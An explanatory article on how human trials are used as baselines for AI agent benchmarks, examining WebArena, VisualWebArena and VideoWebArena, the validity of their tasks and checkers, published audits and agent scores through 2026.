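# Human performance on sampled tasks as a check on agent benchmarks

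## What a human trial of benchmark tasks is meant to show

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task over several steps by acting in an environment, such as a web browser, a desktop computer or a command line. An agent benchmark is a collection of such tasks and a method for scoring the results. Developers use the share of tasks an agent passes to compare systems and track progress. The people who build these benchmarks often ask human participants to attempt some of the tasks too. They publish the participants' success rate, called the human baseline, next to the agents' scores, and many cite it as evidence that the tasks make sense and can be done. How well the baseline supports that claim depends on what a task consists of and where it can go wrong.

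### The parts of a task

Marking a multiple-choice test means comparing answers with labels, but evaluating an agent is more complicated. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) describe how agent benchmarks generally work. The agent receives a task, an environment and a set of tools, acts for several rounds, and produces an outcome (a text, a piece of code, a changed database). The benchmark then has to evaluate that outcome with a method written for the purpose.

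In an invented example, the instruction is "Renew the library books that are due this week." The environment is a copy of a public library's website, with the agent logged in as a borrower and the date set to Wednesday 14 May. The borrower has five loans, of which three are due by Sunday 18 May, one on Tuesday 20 May and one in June. The agent's tools let it click, type and scroll on the site. The checker is the program, reference answer or judge that decides whether an attempt passed. Here it is a short program that inspects the library's records afterwards and passes the attempt if the three loans due by Sunday have been renewed and the other two have not.

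Any of these parts can be faulty. *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (Lue Chee Lip, Moraski and colleagues, 2026), an audit of a benchmark of command-line work, lists several more parts, including files, software dependencies and the reference solution, which the task's author supplies and runs to show that the task can be passed. When no agent passes a task, the leaderboard score is zero whether the agents lack the ability, the instruction leaves out something essential, the server is down or the checker tests for the wrong thing.

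Benchmarks wrongly record failures often enough to matter. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) re-examined 150 attempts that five web and desktop benchmarks had recorded as failures. Two language models labelled all of them from the logs and screenshots, and human reviewers judged 104, including every case on which the models disagreed. The paper concluded that 15.3 percent of the recorded failures were wrong verdicts. In 10.7 percent, the agent had done what the task asked but the checker failed it (a false negative), and in 4.7 percent the task itself was broken. One desktop task about the battery percentage was impossible because the benchmark's virtual machine had an empty power-supply directory. A search for a restaurant ran into a search-engine error and then a CAPTCHA. Another agent correctly listed five book recommendations but was marked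 as failing.

The agents were at fault in 122 of the 150 failures. But the share of wrong verdicts ranged from none of 24 on one benchmark to five of 23 on two others, and a reader cannot tell from a score alone how often a benchmark's verdicts are wrong. The audit sampled only recorded failures, so it does not measure false positives, which are incorrect attempts that a checker passes.

### How the trial usually runs

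When agents fail a benchmark's tasks, a human trial looks like a natural way to tell whether the agents or the tasks are at fault. If people can pass the tasks, the fault presumably lies with the agents. The procedure hardly varies. The builders draw a sample of tasks, because people are slow and their time is expensive. They give each participant the instruction and an interface to work in, score the attempts with the benchmark's checker, and report a percentage. For *OmniSmartHome*, a benchmark of spoken requests to a household assistant, Jung, Yoo and colleagues (2026) sampled 400 episodes, about a quarter of the total, and split them between two participants who worked from the same task specification as the agents. The paper cites earlier agent benchmarks as precedent for testing people on a subset.

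Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026) ran a more careful human trial in *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*. Their benchmark, BreakingWeb, has 519 tasks on seven self-hosted websites. Each task has two forms, one on the normal site and one with a deliberate complication, such as a "Saved" message that appears although the site has saved nothing. The human sample had 140 tasks, four for each website at each difficulty level. Participants saw the website in one window and, in another, the instruction, a timer and buttons for submitting the attempt or giving up. The screen did not show them the complication or what the checker would look for. The four main participants worked only on websites they had not designed, and no one received both the normal and complicated forms of the same task. On the normal sites, they passed 76.4 percent of the tasks at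 the first attempt and 80.7 percent when they repeated the task immediately afterwards.

A human trial can show that the checker recognises a completed task only if the checker scores the attempts. If a researcher marks them by eye, the trial shows only that people can do the tasks. *MindTopo* (2026), a benchmark of spatial reasoning, used the same parser and scorer for people's answers as for the models'. On planning tasks, success was determined by the final state of the environment, not by participants' own reports. A human score also covers only the tasks people attempted. Participants scored 99.87 percent on planning, but they worked on an earlier release whose items became the benchmark's Easy level, and nobody has annotated the Hard level.

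### What builders use the percentage for

The most modest use of a human trial is to show that tasks are solvable. A task is solvable if at least one course of action open to the performer completes it and passes the checker. Yin and colleagues list this first among their reasons for recording people. In *ComponentBench* (2026), which diagnoses how agents handle individual interface components, three annotators completed all 278 tasks of a validation subset, which shows that those tasks are solvable, at least by people working through that interface. The relevant result is how many tasks have at least one pass, so a table of individual tasks would be more informative than an average success rate.

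Builders also use human trials to check coherence, meaning that a task's instruction, starting state and checker all describe the same goal. For this purpose, people's reports about the tasks are much more useful than their scores. In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of long desktop workflows, two independent annotators complete each task, then check whether the instruction can be carried out in the environment and whether the scoring rubric captures the intended outcome. When the annotators disagree, the builders revise the task or its rubric, and they drop tasks that remain ambiguous or infeasible.

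The annotator instructions for *GameDevBench* (2026), which tests agents on video-game development, allow any tool, including a coding agent, because the aim is to find errors in the task rather than to measure the annotator's ability. The common faults they list are a task description that says to change "the skybox" when three different settings might qualify, and a test that looks for an object under a name the description never mentioned. This process corrects tasks but doesn't produce a human baseline, and a benchmark can report a human baseline without having had its tasks checked this way.

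Human trials can also help measure difficulty. The median task in *OSWorld 2.0* takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, compared with roughly two minutes in its predecessor, and the developers cite this to show how much longer the new tasks are. Yin and colleagues use people to test whether their complications are hard in general or for agents in particular. The complications lowered people's scores by 10.0 percentage points at the first attempt and six agents' scores by between 17.9 and 27.6 points, which suggests that they are especially hard for agents. Human effort is still an imperfect guide to what agents will find hard, since *OSWorld 2.0* reports that tasks people find easy often remain hard for agents.

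Finally, the human percentage serves as a target. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* reported that the model scored 75.0 percent on OSWorld-Verified, a desktop benchmark, "surpassing human performance at 72.4%". Such comparisons are a long-standing and respectable reason to collect human scores. *BetterBench* (2024), a set of criteria for judging benchmarks, asks for human performance to put model scores in perspective, and gives full marks only if the benchmark's developers explain how they measured it. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) goes further and asks that people work with the same instructions, response format and external tools as the AI system, and that they form a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education.

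Some readers not only compare agents with the human baseline but also treat it as a human ceiling, the highest score one can reasonably expect on the benchmark. That requires an assumption about why people failed the remaining tasks. No agent can honestly pass a task that is broken, but an agent can do better on tasks that people failed because they were tired or careless.

These purposes call for different participants. A benchmark builder needs only one sufficiently skilled person to show that a task can be solved, and an expert is the obvious choice. Comparing agents with people in general requires ordinary participants, whose failures will often be uninformative about the tasks. A builder who cites a single trial for both purposes has probably recruited the wrong people for one of them.

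### Task validity and outcome validity

Calling a benchmark valid makes several claims at once. Zhu and colleagues separate two of them in their Agentic Benchmark Checklist. Task validity means that performers can complete a task if and only if they have the ability being tested. Outcome validity means that the checker passes an attempt if and only if the task was completed. When both hold, passing is equivalent to having the ability, as leaderboard readers assume.

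Each "if and only if" can fail in two ways. Task validity fails when a capable performer cannot complete the task because it is impossible, or when an incapable performer can complete it by taking a shortcut. If all five library books were due this week, an agent could complete the task by pressing "Renew all" without reading a single date. Outcome validity fails when there are false negatives or false positives. A library checker that checked only the three urgent loans would wrongly pass an agent that renewed all five.

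When a person passes the library task, that is evidence that someone with the ability can complete it and that the checker accepts correct work. It does not reveal the shortcut or the lax checker, because a participant who reads the dates and renews the right three books has no reason to find out what else would have passed.

UIUC Kang Lab's *Agentic Benchmark Checklist v1* lists verifying that each task is solvable under task validity, and reporting the results of human experts under the interpretation of results. A benchmark can therefore satisfy one item without the other. In Zhu and colleagues' assessment, the web benchmark WebArena gets credit for its human score but not for verifying that its tasks are solvable.

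### A pass and a failure on one task

For a single task, a human pass shows that the checker accepts at least one route. Lue Chee Lip and colleagues reason the same way about agents: an honest pass shows that a feasible route exists, the absence of passes leaves feasibility undecided, and one accepted route does not prove that the checker would accept every valid one. But a person's route may not be open to the agent. A participant who spotted the due dates on a colour-coded calendar has not shown that an agent restricted to the page's text could find them. A pass also records only that the checker accepted the result. If the checker is lax, the participant may have renewed the wrong books, and only someone who watches the recording will find out.

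A human failure is much harder to read. Suppose a participant attempts the library task and the checker returns a fail.

A participant may fail a sound task through their own mistake. For example, if the list of loans runs over two pages, the participant may overlook the second page and leave one of the three books unrenewed. Such lapses may account for some of the spread in Yin and colleagues' trial, where first-attempt pass rates on the normal sites ranged from 60 to 89 percent across the four main participants, though they did not all have the same tasks. The participant with the lowest rate reached 74 percent on the immediate repeat.

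A participant can also fail because the instruction is ambiguous. Suppose the participant takes "this week" to mean the next seven days and renews the book due on Tuesday along with the other three. The checker uses a calendar week that ends on Sunday, so it fails the attempt because of the extra renewal. The participant's reading was defensible, but the instruction could describe either of two goals, so the task lacks coherence.

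A careful participant who understood everything can also fail because of the environment. Suppose the website takes its date from the server's real clock instead of the fixed date of 14 May. By the time of the trial, every loan is months overdue, and the button is grey because the library does not renew overdue books. The task is then impossible, as is reading a battery level from a machine with no power-supply data.

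The remaining part to examine is the checker. This participant renews each book from the book's page, and the due dates change correctly. But the checker reads a log that records only renewals made with the button on the loans page, because the author had that button in mind. It finds no entries and returns a false negative.

All four attempts score zero, so telling them apart requires information beyond the score. Yin and colleagues gave participants an optional form with boxes for a suspected bug, an ambiguous instruction and an alternate valid strategy, and their lead annotator reviewed every flag. An immediate second attempt helps to expose slips. A second participant helps less than one might expect. Everyone fails the task with the wrong clock, but everyone would also fail a sound task that was too hard for them. Some people pass and others fail the tasks with the unclear week or the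 incomplete log, which looks exactly like a difference in skill in the results.

When Yin and colleagues had a second person repeat 35 of their task versions, the two people's results on the practised attempt agreed for only 68.6 percent of them, and 11 went to adjudication. Without adjudication, a task would be classed as solvable if either person passed. That classification is correct, but in the library example the incomplete log would stay in the benchmark, and every agent that renews a book from the book's own page would fail.

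## WebArena: graduate students on 170 web tasks

WebArena is a benchmark of 812 web tasks that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University released in 2023. In *WebChoreArena*, Miyai, Zhao and colleagues (2025) call it the "de facto standard" for evaluating agents that browse the web, and they built a harder benchmark on its websites. Two groups of people have attempted samples of WebArena's tasks, and several teams have since searched the tasks and checkers for faults, so it is a good case for studying how much a human score reveals about a benchmark's faults.

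### The tasks and their checkers

*WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) includes an online shop, a discussion forum filled with Reddit posts, a copy of GitLab (a site where programmers store and review code) and the administration pages of an online store. It also provides a map, an offline Wikipedia, user manuals, a calculator and a scratchpad as aids. The tasks come from templates with blanks that an annotator fills in to produce several tasks. One template asks for an account on one site identical to the user's account on another, with the names of the two sites left blank. The benchmark has 241 templates, with an average of 3.3 tasks each.

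If the task is a question, the checker compares the performer's answer with a reference answer. Depending on the task, the answer must match the reference exactly, contain certain phrases, or have the same meaning as the reference according to a language model. If the task is to change a website, a short program looks for the change on the page or in the site's database. A few tasks are deliberately infeasible, and the right response is to say so. For example, the shop's website gives no contact number, so a performer asked for it should answer "N/A".

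Small choices in a checker can affect whether someone passes. One task is to post a question on the forum about "whether I need a car in NYC". The checker in an earlier version of Zhou and colleagues' paper looks for that whole phrase in the post, while the one in the later version looks only for "a car in NYC". Someone who posted "Do I need a car in NYC?" would have failed the first check and passed the second.

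To produce WebArena's reference answers, two annotators answered each question independently, and a third decided when they disagreed. Annotators had to carry out the tasks in full, so this was a human trial of a kind, and it covered far more tasks than the one the paper reports as human performance. But annotators who know the site and the purpose of the task are less likely to notice that a stranger would read the instruction differently.

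### The 2023 human study

WebArena's human baseline comes from five computer science graduate students, who were given one task from each of 170 templates. Elsewhere, the paper reports 241 templates and does not explain the difference. If 241 is right, no participant saw a task from the other 71.

The students passed 78.24 percent of the tasks and took 110 seconds on average. The paper gives only percentages, but the numbers of tasks follow from them:

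| Tasks | Attempted | Passed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information seeking | 79 | 59 | 74.68% |
| All others | 91 | 74 | 81.32% |
| Feasible | 163 | 126 | 77.30% |
| Infeasible | 7 | 7 | 100% |
| All | 170 | 133 | 78.24% |

The numbers fit only if each task counts once, so the score contains no second attempts and no second opinions.

The best agent, built on GPT-4, passed 14.41 percent. The comparison was slightly uneven because the students were advised to answer "N/A" if a task seemed impossible, while GPT-4 achieved its best score without that advice. Their instructions were otherwise largely the same. With the advice, GPT-4 gave up on 54.9 percent of the feasible tasks and its score fell to 11.70 percent. The gap between the
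students and the best agent was more than 60 points, large enough to show that the agents of 2023 were far behind even if a good many tasks were faulty.

Zhou and colleagues also watched the recordings to see why the students had failed. They attributed half of the 37 failures to misread instructions (giving the travel distance instead of the travel time), incomplete answers (giving a customer's name without the email address) and incomplete executions (filling in only part of a product form). In the other half, the students missed the goal of the task altogether.

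This account mentions no faulty tasks or checkers. There may have been none among the 37 failures, but the categories cover only the participant's mistakes, not faults in the benchmark. Confusing distance with time is plainly the participant's mistake, but ambiguous instructions may have caused other misreadings.

Many of the tasks need specialist knowledge. WebArena notes in an appendix that an average user may not know what a git merge request is (a proposal to add changes to a shared code project) or how to create a product in a store's administration pages. The tasks were meant to have outcomes that are easy to imagine, even if an ordinary person could not carry them out. Because the participants were computer science students, their score of 78.24 percent does not estimate how well people in general would do. It may not be an expert score either, since the students had probably used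 GitLab but may never have run an online shop.

### Sampling one task per template

Sampling one task per template let the students cover 170 different task patterns in 170 attempts. A random draw of the same size would have picked several tasks from some templates and none from many others. But nobody in the study attempted the other 642 tasks, or 79 percent of the benchmark.

How much that matters depends on where the faults are. If a template's wording is vague, all its tasks have the same problem, and one attempt has a fair chance of exposing it. But one attempt can miss faults that depend on how the template's blanks are filled. A student who creates a Reddit account to match a GitLab one tests Reddit's registration form, but the next task from the template might ask for a GitLab account to match one at the shop. That task depends on a different form and a different check, either of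 which could be broken. The reference answers to questions also differ from task to task, so one can be wrong while the others from the same template are right.

Difficulty varies within a template too. In their earlier version, Zhou and colleagues contrast "Fork metaseq", which means copying one code project, with "Fork all repos from Facebook", which means finding Facebook's account and copying every project in it. The GPT-4 agent completed the first but failed the second because it searched for projects called Facebook, found none and declared the task impossible. Of the 61 templates in which GPT-4 passed at least one task, it passed every task in only four. People are presumably more consistent, but a study with one attempt per template cannot measure by how much.

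The human and agent scores also weight templates differently. The human score counts each sampled template once, but an agent's score usually covers all 812 tasks, so a template with six tasks counts six times as much as a template with one. If people did worse on the larger templates, 78.24 percent would be too high to compare with the agents' scores, and if they did better, it would be too low. Averaging an agent's scores over templates would make the comparison fairer.

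### A second group of students

OSWorld, a desktop benchmark, later compared its tasks with WebArena's by having people attempt a sample of 100 WebArena tasks. The conditions were the same as in OSWorld's own human trial, where the participants were college computer science students who had basic software skills but had never seen the tasks. People passed 88 percent of the WebArena sample, almost ten percentage points more than the graduate students had.

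Chance might explain the gap. If every attempt were independent, a gap this large would arise about one time in twenty, but attempts by the same few people are not independent, which makes large gaps more common. The samples also differed. A sample drawn from all 812 tasks favours templates with many tasks and can include templates that the first study missed.

Scoring could also explain the gap. The OSWorld team recorded whether each attempt was correct. If it relied on human judgement rather than WebArena's checkers, it would have accepted right answers in the wrong format. Even if it used the checkers, it may have used a later version, and the example of the car in New York shows that they were still being loosened. Skill is a less obvious explanation because nothing suggests that college students should do better than graduate students on these tasks, although a few careful participants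 can change the result of a small trial by several points. Preparation could matter too, and later researchers gave people video tutorials for WebArena tasks.

The two groups' times can't be compared directly, because the first group's 110 seconds is a mean and the second group's 35 seconds is a median. A few very long attempts raise a mean but barely change a median.

Dividing the ten points among these causes would require the individual results from both trials. The share of impossible tasks is probably well below the 22 percent that the graduate students failed, though human scores aren't enough to determine how far below. *WebATLAS* (2025), which presents a web agent with a memory, cites the 78 percent as evidence that many WebArena tasks "cannot be performed". But if 22 percent of the tasks were impossible, a random hundred would very rarely contain 88 that people could do, as the second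 trial's sample did. The graduate students' failures also included half-completed forms, which somebody else could have completed.

### What auditors found

Drawing on three earlier papers, Miyai and colleagues estimate that about 20 percent of WebArena tasks have ambiguous instructions or annotation errors. In one example, the task is to buy the highest-rated product in a category for under $20. The reference answer is that this can't be done, because the shop doesn't sort by rating and the category has too many products to go through. An agent bought a product with a 100 percent rating, the highest possible, and was marked as failing even though it had found a way to do what the annotator thought impractical.

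A person who glanced at the long list and gave up would have passed this task, so the students' perfect score on infeasible tasks is weaker evidence than it looks. It shows that the students and annotators agreed on when to stop, but both could have been wrong.

In *WebArena Verified*, El Hattami, Thakkar and colleagues (2025) audited all 812 tasks. They clarified ambiguous instructions, repaired checkers that did not match their tasks, and replaced searching answers for phrases with comparisons that recognise different ways of writing the same date, price or address. For tasks that change something on a website, the new checkers confirm that the change reached the server.

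The company ServiceNow publishes the result as a software package. As its *Welcome to WebArena-Verified* explains, an agent now fills in a form instead of answering in free text. The form has fixed fields for the kind of task (retrieving information, changing something or navigating to a page), whether the agent succeeded and any data it found. If a task asks for monthly order counts and the agent writes "Jan", "Feb" and "March", the checker converts all three to full month names before comparing them. The checker reads a log of the browser's traffic with the server to see what the agent did on the site, whereas the original looked for text at a particular place on a page. The new version does not use a language model as a judge.

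The form also catches some false positives. In some tasks that ask for data, the original checker only tested whether the agent had reached the right page, so an agent could pass without reading the data. The new checker requires the agent to report that it was retrieving information and to supply what it found, so such an agent would fail.

Another repair concerns Task 10, which asks for the "full address" of every US international airport within 60 kilometres' drive of Niagara Falls. ServiceNow's *v1.0.0* documentation quotes an agent that replied with a sentence containing a street, town, county, state, postcode and country. The repaired task asks for each airport's name, state and postcode. This removes the ambiguity but changes the task slightly, since finding the street is no longer necessary. The quoted reply would have been wrong even with a better checker, because it gave only the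 airport at Buffalo and the corrected answer also includes the one at Niagara Falls.

El Hattami and colleagues' changes reduced false negatives by about 11 percent on the one agent they tested. The human score should not be adjusted by that amount, because false negatives depend heavily on how a performer phrases answers. A strict checker will wrongly reject answers from an agent that writes long sentences more often than those from a student who types a name and a postcode.

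More recently, Gan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, ran GPT-5.5 in four configurations on WebArena-Lite, a selection of 165 tasks that *WebATLAS* describes as quality-controlled. People then reviewed the attempts that the original checker had failed. They changed a verdict only if the records showed that the agent had met the task's requirements, and an agent's own claim of success did not count. In the best configuration, the number of successes rose from 51 to 63. Across all four, the review raised the success rate by between 5.45 and 8.49 percentage points. The checker had rejected between 15.5 and 24.6 percent of the attempts finally counted as successes. Strict formatting requirements were a common cause of these rejections, and sometimes the final check missed a correct change that the agent had made.

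The reviewers looked only at recorded failures, so any false positives remain in the corrected scores. The audit still shows that selecting better tasks does not fix the checkers. If Zhou and colleagues scored the students with the same kind of checker, some of the 37 human failures may also have been correct.

### Whether people failed the faulty tasks

It should be possible to find out, because the recordings of the students' attempts are public and ServiceNow's *WebArena-Verified* (2026) includes both the original task file and the corrected one. Someone could look up what the auditors changed in each of the 37 tasks that people failed. Nobody appears to have published this comparison.

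The comparison would take some judgement, because not every change to a task repairs a fault. ServiceNow's *Updating WebArena-Verified Data* gives the example of correcting "Telll me" to "Tell me" in Task 94, a typo that is very unlikely to have made anyone fail. Every task also has the new answer format. The comparison would have to separate changes that could alter a verdict from those that could not, and cover the 133 tasks that people passed as well as the 37 they failed.

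If roughly a fifth of the sampled tasks were faulty, in line with Miyai and colleagues' estimate, that would be about 34 tasks. If the students failed all of them, the faults would account for 34 of the 37 failures, leaving only three that were the students' own mistakes. If the faults made no difference, the students would have failed about seven of the 34, the same proportion as among the other tasks, and passed the remaining 27.

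The human score would be excellent at detecting faulty tasks in the first case and useless for that purpose in the second. The paper's description of the failures is closer to the second case, because people also leave out an email address when the task is sound. People can also pass a faulty task by luck, for instance by giving up early on the $20 shopping task.

The students' score was also measured with the original tasks and checkers, so it is not a baseline for the repaired version. A new baseline would be fairly easy to collect. ServiceNow's introductory guide includes a script that opens a browser for a person, records the traffic, and then prompts them to choose the task type and outcome from a menu. The checker scores the person's files the same way it scores an agent's.

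### Agent scores since 2023

Agents have closed most of the gap with the graduate students, who scored 78.24 percent. Steel.dev, a company that sells browser infrastructure, keeps a list of results on the original WebArena. The highest score on it is 74.3 percent, for a system called WebTactix, followed by OpAgent with 71.6 percent and ColorBrowserAgent with 71.2. The WebTactix result was reported in February 2026 and used the DeepSeek-V3.2 model, so the list does not show what the strongest models of late 2026 could do. OpenAI reported 67.3 percent for GPT-5.4 on WebArena-Verified in March 2026, but that benchmark uses different checkers, so its scores are not comparable with those on the original.

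At this level, the choice of human score matters a great deal. An agent that passed 80 percent of the tasks would be ahead of the first group of students and well behind the second. Miyai and colleagues note that the faults had little effect while agents scored poorly but now limit the highest performance that WebArena can reliably measure.

The agent scores also don't all measure the same thing. WebTactix passed 594 tasks, but its percentage excludes 13 of the 812 tasks from the total; with those included, it would be 73.2%. For another agent, *Surfer 2* (2025) added short instructions for different categories of task and had five copies of a language model vote on whether an answer was correct. *Web$hell* (2026) uses WebArena-Verified but covers only 789 tasks, because the researchers could not download the Wikipedia data needed for the other 23. Nobody can do those 23 tasks without that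 data, including any that a student passed in 2023.

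## VisualWebArena and VideoWebArena: effort and instruction in human scores

Two later benchmarks reuse WebArena's websites and checking methods, and their human trials show more about why people fail. VisualWebArena's tasks require looking at pictures. VideoWebArena pairs tasks from both older benchmarks with video tutorials, and its human trial compared people who had watched a tutorial with people who had not.

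### Seven students on 230 visual tasks

*VisualWebArena*, by Koh, Lo and colleagues (2024), has 910 tasks on WebArena's shop and forum and a new classified ads site. One task includes a photograph and asks the performer to add "something like what the man is wearing" to a wish list. Many products fit this description, so the checker uses an image-reading model to test whether the chosen one is a polo shirt and whether it is green. Forty-six of the tasks cannot be completed, and the performer has to explain why.

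Seven college students attempted 230 of the tasks, one per template, and passed 88.7 percent. The percentages for the three sites are consistent with 51 passes out of 56 on the classifieds site, 54 out of 62 on the forum and 99 out of 112 in the shop, for a total of 204 passes and 26 failures. The best agent in the main comparison, built on OpenAI's GPT-4V, passed 16.37 percent of the full benchmark. As with WebArena, the sample did not cover every template. The paper counts 314, so the students attempted no tasks from 84 of them.

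Several of the students had helped create the tasks. Koh and colleagues made sure that nobody attempted a task they had written, so no one could answer from memory. But people who have worked on a benchmark know other useful things, such as how its websites are laid out, that a few tasks are impossible, and what the checkers expect.

Knowing what the checkers expect can decide whether a performer passes. Andrade, Cha and colleagues (2025) point out in *Let's Think in Two Steps* that some tasks beginning "Find me the" require the performer to finish on the item's own page, although the instruction does not mention this. A student who had written similar tasks would probably open the page, but a stranger might spot the right item in the search results and stop there. So 88.7 percent from these students is weaker evidence that the instructions are clear than the same score from seven strangers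 would be.

### Misreading, giving up and not checking

Koh and colleagues describe the failures but don't count them. Most were minor slips in which a student misread the instruction or missed part of it. One student, asked to add an item to the wish list, put it in the shopping cart. Nothing was wrong with that task, and the student would probably have passed it after rereading the instruction.

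Other students gave up on tasks that show an image and ask for the post containing it, on a forum with 31,464 posts. They often searched for five to ten minutes, failed to find the post and concluded that the task was impossible. This was a sensible guess, since one in twenty of the benchmark's tasks is impossible. But the score therefore depends partly on how long seven students were willing to search, and a bonus for each correct answer might have raised it. A failed search also leaves open whether the forum contained the post.

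In many shopping tasks, the students did not look through every page of candidates before choosing the cheapest or best-reviewed product. They understood the goal and could use the site, but stopped looking too soon. They probably did this more often than their failures show, because the shortcut sometimes works. Andrade and colleagues describe an agent that had to buy the cheapest product of a certain kind and passed by buying the first search result. A student who did the same would also have passed, without showing any ability to compare prices.

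### Whether 88.7 percent is a ceiling

Koh and colleagues inferred that strong agents would be well placed to handle these failures and might exceed people in both success and speed. This is plausible, since a program can open forty pages of search results without getting bored. But it was a prediction about future agents. The agents of 2024 also gave up too early, which the paper lists among their frequent faults.

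If the inference is right, 88.7 percent is roughly what people score when they read each instruction once and stop searching after ten minutes. It is not a human ceiling, because more patient people would beat it as well. The highest score an honest performer could reach depends on how many tasks and checkers are faulty, which can't be determined from the students' failures.

Andrade and colleagues did find wrong target items, wrong prices, and checkers that mishandled punctuation and time zones. They also found checkers that were too lenient. In one template, the task is to subscribe to every forum whose name starts with a given letter and whose top posts include a certain kind of picture. In some versions no forum qualified, so an agent that did nothing could pass. A student who gave up would also have passed, as on WebArena's $20 shopping task.

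The students' score looks surprisingly high given how the checkers have scored agents. *An Illusion of Progress?* (2025) reports that VisualWebArena's checkers passed only 58.2 percent of the attempts that experts judged successful in *AgentRewardBench* (2025), a collection of agents' attempts at web tasks. If the checkers had rejected correct attempts by the students at the same rate, a group that did everything right would have scored about 58 percent. So either the students avoided most of these false negatives, perhaps because several of them knew what the checkers would accept, or somebody scored their attempts more leniently.

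False negatives also depend on the performer, as on WebArena. In *AgentRewardBench*, the checkers gave agents based on GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL equal scores on VisualWebArena, but the experts put GPT-4o's success rate more than 14 percent higher.

### The same tasks with and without a tutorial

For *VideoWebArena*, Jang, Li and colleagues (2024) recorded 74 narrated tutorials, almost four hours in total, on how to do the tasks in WebArena and VisualWebArena. They matched 1,621 existing tasks to these videos and wrote 400 new tasks that depend on a detail in a video, such as finding the first red vehicle shown.

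For the human trial, they chose one existing task for each tutorial. Two people attempted each task, one after watching the tutorial and one without it, and a third person verified the result. People who had watched the tutorial succeeded more often and needed fewer steps:

| Tasks from | Tutorial | Success rate | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | No | 82.6% | 12.0 |
| WebArena | Yes | 93.1% | 6.1 |
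| VisualWebArena | No | 72.7% | 12.4 |
| VisualWebArena | Yes | 88.6% | 8.2 |

This design rules out the possibility that one group had easier tasks, which complicates most comparisons between human trials. It does not rule out differences between the people, because nobody attempted the same task under both conditions. That would have been hard to arrange, since a person who has done a task once already knows how to do it.

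The participants were three of the paper's authors, though none attempted a task whose tutorial they had made. Even the "no tutorial" scores therefore come from people who knew the websites and had recorded tutorials for other tasks on them. Newcomers might have gained more from watching a video.

The samples are small. Jang and colleagues do not report how the 74 tasks were divided between the two benchmarks, but if each attempt counts once, 44 is the only number of VisualWebArena tasks that produces both 88.6 and 72.7 percent. Jang and colleagues would then have passed 39 with the tutorial and 32 without it, a difference of seven tasks. That leaves 30 tasks for WebArena, where a gap of ten points is about three tasks. No number of tasks up to 74 produces both WebArena percentages, so at least one of them may contain an error or leave out some attempts. The direction of the effect is believable,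 especially since the number of steps fell so sharply, but its size is uncertain.

### What a tutorial supplies

Jang and colleagues attribute many of the failures to "human carelessness or interpretation mistakes". Carelessness alone would not explain why people without tutorials failed more often, unless they happened to be more careless. A tutorial could have helped them in two ways, which have different implications for the benchmark.

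The video tutorial could teach people how to use the website, such as where GitLab keeps the list of issues or how to sort a category by price. Someone who fails for lack of this knowledge has failed a sound task. But the tutorial could also show when a task counts as finished. A viewer who sees the presenter open an item's page before stopping learns the unwritten rule that Andrade and colleagues found in the "Find me the" tasks. The video then makes up for an incomplete instruction, and failures without it are partly the benchmark's fault. A list of the tasks that people passed only with the tutorial would help separate these two kinds of failure, because someone could check whether each instruction stated everything the task required.

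The new tasks about details in the videos provide clearer evidence that people fail tasks that can be done. As a quality check, a second author completed each of the 400 tasks before the human trial. In the trial, an author who had not written the task attempted it with access to the video. The trial covered one task from each of 111 templates, and people completed 82 of them (73.9 percent). Somebody had already completed each of the other 29 during the quality check, so the score alone could wrongly suggest that a quarter of the tasks were broken.

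Participants also answered a question about the relevant detail in each video and got 88 of the 111 right. At least six of the 29 failures therefore happened after the person had found the necessary information and only had to use it on the website.

### Different scores from similar tasks

On VisualWebArena, the seven students scored 88.7 percent without a tutorial. VideoWebArena reports that its own authors scored 72.7 percent without a tutorial and 88.6 percent with one. VideoWebArena also used only feasible templates and a much smaller sample, and a person verified the results, so the similar scores don't mean that the students had as much instruction as the tutored authors. A reader who knew only one of these scores could put human performance on VisualWebArena as low as 73 percent or as high as 89 percent, depending on the score.

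WebArena's human scores vary in much the same way. They were 78.24 percent and 88 percent in the two earlier trials, then 82.6 percent without a tutorial and 93.1 percent with one. Samples and scoring differed, but the participants' patience and preparation probably also account for much of the spread.

A human score is therefore hard to interpret unless the builders report how long people could search, whether they had an incentive to continue, and what they had learned about the websites beforehand. These conditions matter less for showing that a task can be solved, because one person passing it is enough. In the paired trial, at least one person passed each of at least 39 of the 44 VisualWebArena tasks. The count is higher if anyone without a tutorial passed a task that the tutored person failed.

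### Agents' scores since 2024

Agents did not benefit from the tutorials at first. GPT-4o scored 19.8 percent on the VisualWebArena tasks without them, 11.6 percent with a written summary of the video, and 9.5 percent with selected frames from it. Jang and colleagues observed that the extra material distracted the agents, which began to issue several actions at once or refer to buttons by the wrong label.

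How the material was presented affected the agent's success. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Online Videos at Inference Time for Computer-Use Agents*, cut the same tutorials into short demonstrations and let an agent choose at most one for each step. Its success rate on WebArena, excluding the map tasks, rose from 47.3 to 51.5 percent. On GitLab, where specialist knowledge is most useful, it rose from 33.9 to 44.1 percent. Transcripts of the videos raised the overall rate only to 47.9 percent.

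Making agents more thorough also raises their scores. Andrade and colleagues added a reviewer, a language model that first describes what a good attempt would involve and then judges the agent's work against that description. When the reviewer found a problem, the agent kept working. This raised the agent's score on VisualWebArena from 45 to 54 percent, while a reviewer that judged the work without first writing a description raised it only to 46. The paper compares the 54 percent with a human score of 89 percent, which matches the students' result from 2024. The agent probably worked from the repaired instructions, which told it to open the item's page, a step the students had to know or guess.

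Other published scores on VisualWebArena are in the same range. *WALT* (2025), a system in which agents build their own tools for each website, reached 52.9 percent. *The Tool Illusion* (Lou, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reran WALT with GPT-5 and reported 51.9 percent with the tools and 52.8 percent without them. *WebChallenger* (Hwang, Zhang and Padwal, 2026) reports 48.7 percent for an agent built from small open models. All these scores are well below every human score on the benchmark, including the 72.7 percent from people without tutorials.

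But nobody appears to have published a VisualWebArena score for the strongest models of late 2026. The nearest substitute is *WebArena-Pro* (2026), a newer benchmark with different tasks. In November 2026, OpenAI's Codex running GPT 6.1 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Code running Claude Opus 5.5 each passed 62.3 percent of its tasks with a limit of 50 steps.

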